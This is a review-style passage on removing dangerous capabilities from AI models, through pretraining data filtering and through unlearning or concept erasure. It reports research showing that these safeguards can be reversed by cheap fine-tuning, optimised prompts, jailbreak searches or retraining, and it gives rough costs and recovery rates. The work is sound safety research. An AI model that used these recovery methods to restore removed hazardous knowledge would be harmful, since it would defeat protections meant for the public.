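|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
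| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but with diminishing effect. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than the number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced an unsafe output rate of 20.6% when the researchers mixed them into nearly 8 million images and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. On harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, so an ordinary user would not notice the difference.

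The data naturally contained 1.2% unsafe images, and removing them lowered the unsafe rate by only 4 points. The team retrained both models from four other random starting points. The unsafe rate averaged 21.8% without the filter and 17.7% with it, so the effect is probably real but modest.

Removing the unsafe images had no clear effect on three standard quality measures. FID compares the overall statistics of 30,000 generated images with those of real photographs. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and ImageReward predicts how much people would like it. FID, where lower is better, ranged only from 26.3 to 28.1 across the seven models. The 0% model had the worst FID and ImageReward scores, but the differences were too small to mean much.

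These measures would probably miss the faults that Stable Diffusion users complained about. FID is calculated over thousands of everyday scenes, so a few people with an extra arm would barely change it. A picture of a deformed person lying on grass can still get a good CLIPScore, because it does contain a person and grass. ImageReward is more likely to penalise the deformity, but a fault confined to a few poses would have little effect on an average over thousands of images. A more direct test would be to generate people in many poses with both models and have human judges count the malformed ones.

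The filter was also much lighter than Stability AI's appears to have been. It removed 1.2% of the images, while the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed enough photographs of people to weaken the model's portraits. The training images were AI-generated, mostly by the FLUX models and partly by Midjourney. Those generators had already learned anatomy from their own data, so the new model could learn it from their images. *No Safe Dose* is good evidence that a narrow filter need not lower overall quality, but it does not test the complaint about bodies.

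The 16.6% rate at zero contamination is harder to explain than the increase as contamination grows. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that four different classifiers all called safe. The stricter filter discarded a further 14.7% of the data, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. In case the AI-made images were the source of the problem, they also trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered by LlavaGuard, and the rate rose to 23.1%.

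Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model composes unsafe images out of safe parts. An image model learns objects, postures, materials and the relations between them, and it can combine them in ways that no training picture showed. For example, a model that has seen people, knives and red paint in separate harmless pictures can put them together as a wounded person. The results also vary by chance. When the team ran 256 of the prompts through the 0% model 16 times each, about 57% never led to an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did, so one safe picture doesn't mean the model can't draw an unsafe one.

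The researchers reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others. Some of the pictures counted in the 0% model's final unsafe rate of 16.6% may be malformed rather than unsafe, because malformed pictures seem to trigger the classifier. Partway through training, when the model's pictures were still crude, its unsafe rate was about 30%, roughly twice the final rate.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate rose again when the pictures got better. Friedrich and colleagues trained each model further on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The 0% model's rate rose by 8.7 points, more than that of any other model trained on about 8 million images. A much shorter run had the same effect, so excessive training wasn't the cause. The most likely reason is that the extra training made the model better at drawing in general, including at combining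 things. It reduced the filtered models' advantage but didn't eliminate it.

The text encoder made a larger difference than the filter. With an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the 0% model's rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

### Filtering hazardous biology out of a text model

A text answer often depends on a particular fact, which a model can't compose as easily as a picture. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep such facts out of a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

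They first used a language model to extract technical terms from thousands of papers on subjects close to biological weapons. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Milder versions passed flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept the ones it classed as harmless. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

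The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, but found that a model can score well on these without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a test in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without being shown the others.

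| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of the two | 39.7% | 29.9% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (average of four tests) | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than chance when it could not compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice test, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Test-taking tricks, related biology that the filter left in, or both may explain this. Filtering lowered the model's average score on general ability by half a point, while milder filters raised that average slightly.

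The results describe removing a modest amount of knowledge from a model that wasn't very knowledgeable even without filtering. The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the standard biology questions, and it would perform worse than other open-weight models of the same size.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazard-related biology papers, over about 10,000 steps, to test whether the knowledge was gone or only suppressed. They describe the filtered models as resistant throughout, whereas post-training methods failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the competing methods. In Friedrich and colleagues' image models, however, harmless training was enough to raise the unsafe rate. Better drawing skills help a model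 combine familiar things, but improving a model's general English doesn't give it the knowledge of which mutation a laboratory observed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse this filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, since even the WMDP materials, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous information, were expensive to make. Nobody has measured how much the quality of that text matters.

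A filtered model can also use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of the relevant paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Filtering therefore offers little protection when someone already has the right document or connects the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues think the uplift would be limited in that case, since people who can find the document can read it themselves. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a technical paper that the person wouldn't understand without help. The developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by giving trusted users a database of the missing facts and withholding it from everyone else.

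The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on hazardous questions. The altered papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Finer filters and what it costs to undo them

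In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. They had too little computing power to train models capable of dangerous work, so they treated medicine as the prohibited subject and tried to preserve biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. The stronger version of the method replaced each marked token with a blank and did not train the model to predict it. This filtering could remove a sentence about food poisoning from an article about farming and leave the rest.

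For any given loss of medical ability, this method reduced ability in biology less than discarding whole documents did. The effect also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, a model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their results in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change.

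Rathi and Radford also asked the models ordinary health questions. Some answers were irrelevant, and some repeated one phrase over and over. Others were mostly coherent but false, such as one that called dry lips a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A judge model rated the answers at least ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. Jailbreaks produce similarly bad answers, so someone who saw only the answers could mistake this for a severe jailbreak tax.

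A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when material on that subject was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the model trained with blanks refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Developers can therefore combine filtering with refusals, though the type of filter matters.

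In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also adjusted the weights to make the model slightly worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. To test how long the effect lasted, they fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering alone resisted fine-tuning for only 100,000 tokens, and one trained with a version of Rathi and Radford's method resisted it for 230,000. Adding the extra steps raised the figure to 2.09 million, about 20 times that of document filtering alone. In the smallest model tested, the gain was only threefold. The extra steps slightly worsened the model's performance on biology questions. Their advantage also faded with longer fine-tuning, after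 which the model was about as good at medical questions as the one trained with blanks.

Document filtering thus withstood 305 million tokens in one study and 100,000 in another. The difference probably comes mostly from what each study measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which a model can learn partly by picking up vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was also trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so it had learned less medicine and was easier to match. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel and can't contain all of medicine. If that is enough to close the gap, either the filtered model still had most of what it needed or the test is a poor measure of medical knowledge.

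Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery was cheap in a different kind of model, the protein language model. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, cost $47 to $79, and made the model slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

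The table compares these results. The tests differ, so the figures give only a rough idea of how durable each filter was.

| Study | Model | Material left out | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text, 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous biology, up to 9% of documents | Resisted up to 305 million tokens; computing under $100 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Text, 1 billion | Medicine, 20% of the text | Matched the unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens |
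| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and extra steps | Text, 1 billion | Medicine, 20% of the text | Matched the unfiltered model after 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Recovered for at most $79 of computing |

It is unclear whether larger models are harder to restore. The share of the original training needed for recovery grew with size in the protein models but shrank in Rathi and Radford's text models, although filtering was still harder to reverse than unlearning there.

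Some developers of biological models already filter their data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have done. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins and reported that this substantially reduced its ability to predict the effects of viral mutations, with little loss elsewhere. Leading developers of text models have disclosed less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect.

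### What a filtered model can rebuild

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. Two other teams had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of their training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. A model needs no rare information to be insulting or agree to a harmful request, so it can learn to do either from almost any large body of text. But the sequence of events in an obscure experiment may appear in only a handful of papers, and if a filter removes them all, the model has no text to learn that sequence from.

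Removing all the prohibited material is difficult because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents but that picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A document filter could have prevented this only by discarding a lot of good English text, which is one reason to filter individual words and phrases instead.

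Models can also generalise from related material that the filter wasn't meant to catch. Maiwald and colleagues' unfiltered protein models became much better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained without any proteins labelled as viral improved about 36% as much, presumably because they had learned rules that apply to all proteins, although the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Most of the measured loss in accuracy from filtering was in a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best. The filter made almost no difference in some other families.

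The image results follow a similar pattern. In *No Safe Dose*, nudity and sexual content depended most closely on the unsafe share of the training data, because a model has to learn what they look like. Hateful scenes and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with that share. Whether a picture is humiliating depends on how its ordinary parts are combined. The difference is one of degree, since the model trained with a 0% unsafe share still drew some nudity.

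Filtering therefore comes closest to removing an ability when the task depends on specific facts that are rare in the data and can't be inferred from the rest of it. When the task mainly requires combining common knowledge, the model can still work out how to do it. Many harmful tasks require both, and a user may be able to supply the rare facts in the prompt.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns reasoning ability, which should also affect how much a model can infer. The biggest text model in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters and no training in conversation or step-by-step reasoning. In tests so far, filtering reduced performance more in larger models, but those tests mostly measured text prediction and recall. A much stronger model might use permitted chemistry or biology to work out some of what its developers left out.

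## Models made to forget after training

Developers can filter a model's training data only before they train it. If a finished model can produce dangerous information, they can train a new one without the source material, which is very expensive, or try to remove the information from the existing one. In text models, removal is called unlearning and involves a short period of extra training. The equivalent for image models, concept erasure, is meant to stop the model from generating a particular subject or style.

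Both methods can make a model fail almost completely at the chosen subject. It is harder to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or just can't access it, because its bad answers would be much the same either way. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to restore the ability.

### How unlearning changes a text model

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP questions, is one of the most widely tested methods. When a text model reads a passage, each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce scrambled activations partway through its layers when the text is hazardous, and the same activations as before when it is not. The later layers therefore receive no usable input on hazardous subjects.

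The training needs a forget set of text on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. It minimises

‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

where h(f) and h(r) are the changed model's activations at one layer for forget and retain text, and h₀(r) are the original model's activations for the same retain text. The vector u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push along it. The first term is small when hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, whatever the text was about. The second is small when ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before, and α sets how much weight that gets.

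An early version of the paper calls the method CUT. CUT pushes the activations in the direction that separates a prompt calling the model a novice from one calling it an expert, rather than in a random direction. The table gives CUT's results on two open-weight models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
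| Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Unlearning most reduced performance on harmless subjects close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and computer science but did much worse in introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to make models forget chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

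They also tested the models on 122 biology questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored similarly on these and the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a substitute for more dangerous material.

Two results seemed to show that CUT did more than hide the knowledge. Simple classifiers did little better than guessing at reading the right answer from the model's activations. An automatic search for jailbreak text worked on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but still got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. However, the search covered just two questions, and neither test changed the model's weights. CUT updates only three layers, so whatever the other layers store remains.

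### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question and θ the weights of the trained model. An unlearning method U has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, someone who could read the unlearned weights perfectly would learn nothing about the answer. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different.

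Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that approximates it. They took a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on some of them and asked it about the others.

The retraining facts contain no information about the test facts, so the model can't learn the answers from them. If unlearning erased the facts, the model will relearn only the ones it is shown and keep guessing at the rest. But if unlearning only gave the model a general tendency not to produce facts of this kind, retraining on some of them should weaken that tendency for all of them. Any improvement on the test facts therefore comes from knowledge that stayed in the weights.

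Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on the retain set, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts they tested came from historical dates, general exam subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the model had to recognise the facts in a different form.

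They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

on the facts left out of the retraining. For everything the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Most of the knowledge had been hidden, not removed.

The recovery rate makes recovery look slightly more complete than it was, because guessing already earns 25%. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, and a lead over guessing about four fifths as large as the original model's. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 38%.

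The results were different for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for invented people. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it stayed below 35% for the other two methods, not far from chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts added by fine-tuning, so they may overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pre-training.

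A model might also hide each fact separately, so that exposing some would not expose the others. To check for this, Deeb and Roger stored birth years in the first half of a model's layers and trained only the second half to conceal those of particular people. Accuracy fell to 35% on the concealed birth years but stayed at 82% on other people's. Retraining raised accuracy on the concealed ones to 83%, so it exposed the hidden facts even in this harder case. It could still fail if the facts were hidden in a more scattered way, so a low score after retraining is good evidence of removal but not proof.

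These were 2024 methods on a small model, but the basic problem remains. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of other data can quickly recover knowledge a model had supposedly forgotten.

### Why surviving prompts does not prove removal

Users who can't retrain a model can still reword their questions, so it also matters whether unlearning survives changes to the prompt.

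Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods across three model families in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They gave each model the WMDP biology questions in several reworded or disguised forms. One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), clearly failed. Its accuracy was about 30% with normal prompts but 57.3% with one kind of changed prompt, compared with 66.5% for the original model.

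The other seven resisted the prompts. RMU and two others did so while keeping roughly their original general ability. The remaining four also scored lower on general knowledge, so they may have resisted partly because they had become less capable overall.

Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust knowledge removal, but retraining results for the same kind of model contradict this. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Retraining on only five samples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, even though none of Jang and colleagues' prompts retrieved it.

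A prompt can only use the connections that the model's current weights provide. If unlearning scrambles the activations at one layer, it may scramble every phrasing of a question, even though the layers before and after keep most of what they held. A small change to the weights can undo the scrambling. Prompt tests can therefore show that knowledge is present, but a failed test is only weak evidence that it is absent. Someone may also find a better prompt later.

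Newer methods can have the same weakness. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method resisted reworded questions, jailbreaks, automatic prompt searches and tests for traces of the training data, but worked less well when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the original data it was meant to forget.

Jang and colleagues also noticed that the unlearned models failed in different ways. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were in the required format, and about 40% of those were right. The ELM model used the right format in 90% of its answers, but only about 30% of those were right. Both models scored around 30% overall because the researchers gave badly formatted answers a score of 25%, the rate expected from guessing. A user would see a lot of broken output from the RMU model and mostly well-formatted but wrong answers from the ELM model.

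### Whether recovery is new learning

Feng and colleagues object that some tests of recovery teach the model what they are supposed to detect. They fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions about invented authors and then tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model was older than the questions, so it couldn't have known the answers. Its accuracy on the new questions still rose significantly, apparently because the two sets shared patterns that made the answers easier to guess. Researchers using this data to test an unlearned model might have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

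Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about automatically optimised prompts. One such prompt from earlier work brought an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Each question has four options, so it takes two bits to specify the right one and about 1,430 bits to specify 55% of the answers. They calculate that the prompt could hold about 1,500 bits, enough to contain those answers itself.

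That only shows that the prompt could store them. Its makers had tuned it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have learned the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They tuned a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, then used it with an ordinary model that had never undergone unlearning, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Part of an apparent recovery may therefore not come from reversing unlearning.

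The objection is much weaker against Deeb and Roger, who designed their test with it in mind. They ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen the invented birth years, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The five-sample result is also hard to explain as new learning. Accuracy rose by more than 32 points, or roughly 400 questions, and five samples are very unlikely to have taught the model that much biology.

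Some other results are less clear. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) required that retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. *BLUR* (2025) tested retraining texts that varied in relevance to the forgotten subject. Even barely related text brought the model's answers closer to those it gave before unlearning, which suggests that the knowledge had been suppressed. Closely related text recovered more, but that could be because it revives old knowledge better or because it supplies some of the missing content.

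A comparison with a third model would separate the two. Suppose researchers retrain three models on the same data: the original, the unlearned one and one that never saw the forbidden material. If their accuracies afterwards are A_o, A_u and A_n, then

share still hidden in the weights = (A_u − A_n) / (A_o − A_n)

For example, with scores of 65%, 57% and 31%, the share would be 76%. The calculation excludes anything the model learned during retraining. Few studies can make this comparison on hazardous subjects because it requires training a second model from scratch without the material.

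A model's score can depend as much on how the test marks answers as on what the model has learned. Feng and colleagues found that the optimised prompt brought accuracy to 53.9% when the model only had to pick a letter, but to 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Retraining produced a similar gap, especially for models unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that trains a model away from its old answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that testing only with multiple-choice questions can make unlearning look more effective than it is and hide damage to what the model should keep.

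Written answers are more relevant to misuse than multiple-choice answers. A model that can again pick the right option has recovered some knowledge, but perhaps not enough to explain a procedure. There is strong evidence that knowledge survives unlearning, but weaker evidence that people can recover it in a usable form, because few of these studies tested that.

Deeb and Roger's test can't fill this gap because it only works for facts that reveal nothing about each other, and a skill such as programming can't be divided into pieces like that. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", recommends also testing for the abilities that the forgotten material would have produced, using tasks that don't repeat its wording.

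### Sturdier unlearning

Most unlearning methods are meant to remove a model's knowledge by changing its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can work even in the ideal case. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a similar model on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical.

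When the team retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. It had behaved like a model that had never seen Korean, but its weights still held much of what it had learned. The team also trained a model with random initial weights to copy the English-only model, and this copy learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

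Distillation means training one model to copy another's outputs, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first apply ordinary unlearning, then distil the result into a fresh model. The new model learns the behaviour its developer wants but little of the knowledge still hidden in the old weights. In some of their experiments, it resisted retraining almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

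Unlearning still has to work reasonably well before distillation. In the arithmetic experiment, a model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the problems it was meant to retain and 6.8% on those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method. Distillation helped the RMU model less.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and using distillation to repair it. The starting weights for the repair are

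(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

where α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights) and β scales the noise. More damage made the forbidden ability harder to restore but took more computing to repair. At its strongest, this method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to sort all of it.

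The saving applies to a developer who already has an unfiltered model. A developer starting from scratch would need the computing for the original training plus another 60% to 80% of that amount, which is more than filtering the data and training once would take. A company that already planned to distil its model would need little extra computing.

The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method, then tried to restore the model's hazardous knowledge with seven kinds of retraining. The model resisted retraining better than it did with unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and MMLU score. The team attributes the weaker results to distilling on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. That is plausible, but no independent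 group seems to have tested the method, and the strongest results come from very small models.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models built with components, called sinks, that a developer can switch off to make the model forget particular material. With the sink for the *Harry Potter* books off, a model relearned the books at almost the same rate as one that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning quickly reversed ordinary unlearning. The developer of an open-weight model would presumably have to delete the sink before release, or anyone could switch it back on. The developer also has to know during training what it may later want to remove.

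*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tries to improve unlearning by changing each table of weights as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately. For every unlearning method tested, this made the forgotten text harder to extract after retraining. Combined with NPO, it kept the model close to one that had never seen the text.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO on Zephyr-7B's knowledge of hazardous biology. NPO alone lowered accuracy to 26%, but retraining on 60 samples raised it to 63%, close to what other studies report for the original model. Adding the paper's method, BECON, limited accuracy to 36% after the same retraining, which is much better but still above guessing. Sixty samples is also a small test compared with the thousands of retraining steps that some filtered models have withstood.

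Researchers also want to predict robustness without attacking every model. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the distance that unlearning moves the weights is a poor predictor, because a large change may mostly affect weights that the model needs for other things. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) instead uses the model's internal activity to give a score from 0, if the knowledge is intact, to 1, if the model has no more of it than one never trained on the material. The score changed little when the researchers retrained the models or compressed their weights, so it may be able to replace some of the slower tests.

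### How concept erasure changes an image model

Most of the work on images uses diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture appears. At each step the model predicts which part of the unfinished picture is noise, and the prompt steers that prediction.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a widely used method, retrains the model to steer away from a concept when the prompt names it. For a concept c and an unfinished picture z, the new prediction should match

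ε₀(z) − η[ε₀(z|c) − ε₀(z)]

where ε₀(z|c) is the original model's prediction when the prompt names the concept and ε₀(z) is its prediction with no prompt. The difference in the brackets is the pull that the word exerts on the picture. Subtracting it makes the word push in the opposite direction, with a strength set by η. Someone who asks the retrained model for a church gets a coherent picture of something else.

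Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training. It calculates new values for the weights that connect words to the picture, so that the concept's name produces something else. The rest of the network, including most of the weights that draw shapes, stays the same.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which erasure might work. The model may avoid the concept but keep the ability to draw it, or it may lose that ability and be unable to draw the concept however someone asks. For text models, these are called suppression and removal.

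The study used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One test searched for an input that would bring the erased concept back. Another had the modified model finish a picture that the original model had begun. The table shows the share of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the erased concept, and the share for unrelated concepts that the model was supposed to keep.

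| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | After searching for an input | Finishing a begun picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, word connections only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD, wider retraining | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
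| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with an ordinary prompt, but the search brought back UCE's erased concepts in 71.2% of pictures. It produced no increase for gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. UCE preserved unrelated concepts best, and gradient ascent damaged them most.

STEREO searches for inputs that revive the concept and trains the model against them. It did well against a new search, but less well when the model only had to finish a picture. A method can evidently become good at resisting the kind of test it was designed for. But a partly finished picture already contains information from the original model, so the new-learning objection applies here too. A model that knows only buildings in general may be able to complete a church from a rough outline.

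### How well erased pictures come back

Lu and colleagues tested erased models without changing their weights. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) instead used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects, including a church, a French horn and a garbage truck, and then briefly retrained the models in two ways. One method used signals that remained in the model, and the other used a small set of example pictures.

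| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | Retraining from remaining signals | Retraining on example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The figures are again the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object. After retraining, objects that ESD had almost completely erased were recognised slightly more often than before the erasure. New learning can't easily explain this, because the more successful retraining did not depend on new pictures of the objects.

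UCE's lower recovery under the same retraining doesn't mean that it removed more, because that retraining is essentially ESD in reverse and so works best on models erased with ESD. Feng and colleagues saw something similar in text models, where recovery took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. Example pictures also restored more of what UCE had erased than of what ESD had erased.

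Recovering one object took an average of about four minutes with example pictures and about six minutes with the model's own signals, on a single consumer graphics card. Restoring a wide range of concepts would presumably take longer.

The recovered pictures are about as recognisable as the originals, but nobody has shown that they are as good. Liu and Zhang found by inspection that retraining from the model's own signals produced pictures close to the originals, while using example pictures gave more varied results and sometimes changed the style. Their other measures were the classifier and a score for how well a picture matches a description. A classifier can recognise a garbage truck even if its wheels are misshapen, and the study reports no ratings by independent viewers.

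For five artists, ESD reduced the average match with the artist's style from 0.219 to 0.093. Retraining from the model's own signals returned it to 0.217, while retraining with example pictures raised it to 0.666. For Caravaggio, the score with example pictures reached 0.971, compared with 0.226 before ESD. A model can't recover more than it once had, so much of the increase must reflect either new learning from the examples or a quirk of the score.

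*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of these methods' weakness to the words they target. After ESD was used to erase the concept of nudity, the model's response to related words, such as "sexual" and "erotic", had hardly changed. Searching for a suitable prompt brought the concept back in 76.1% of cases with ESD and 64.8% with AdvUnlearn, a method that already trains against such prompts.

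The team's remedy aims the erasure at the centre of the whole group of related meanings instead of at one hand-picked word. This cut the search's success rate to 26.1% with ESD and 5.6% with AdvUnlearn. These are large improvements, but the search changes only the prompt. Like the text models that survive every rewording, the new models could still be easy to retrain.

### What sturdier forgetting damages

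In both image and text models, forgetting methods that better resist recovery have often done more damage to what the model should keep. The three image methods that best withstood the search left only 52% to 60% of unrelated pictures recognisable, compared with 75% for UCE. Four of the seven text methods that withstood Jang and colleagues' prompts also reduced the model's general knowledge.

Removing one subject from a model is probably difficult because the model doesn't store each subject separately. Virology shares most of its vocabulary and principles with the rest of biology, and an image model draws churches with the same lines and textures as other buildings. A small change to the model leaves these shared parts intact, so they can be used to recover the removed subject, but a large change damages other abilities too.

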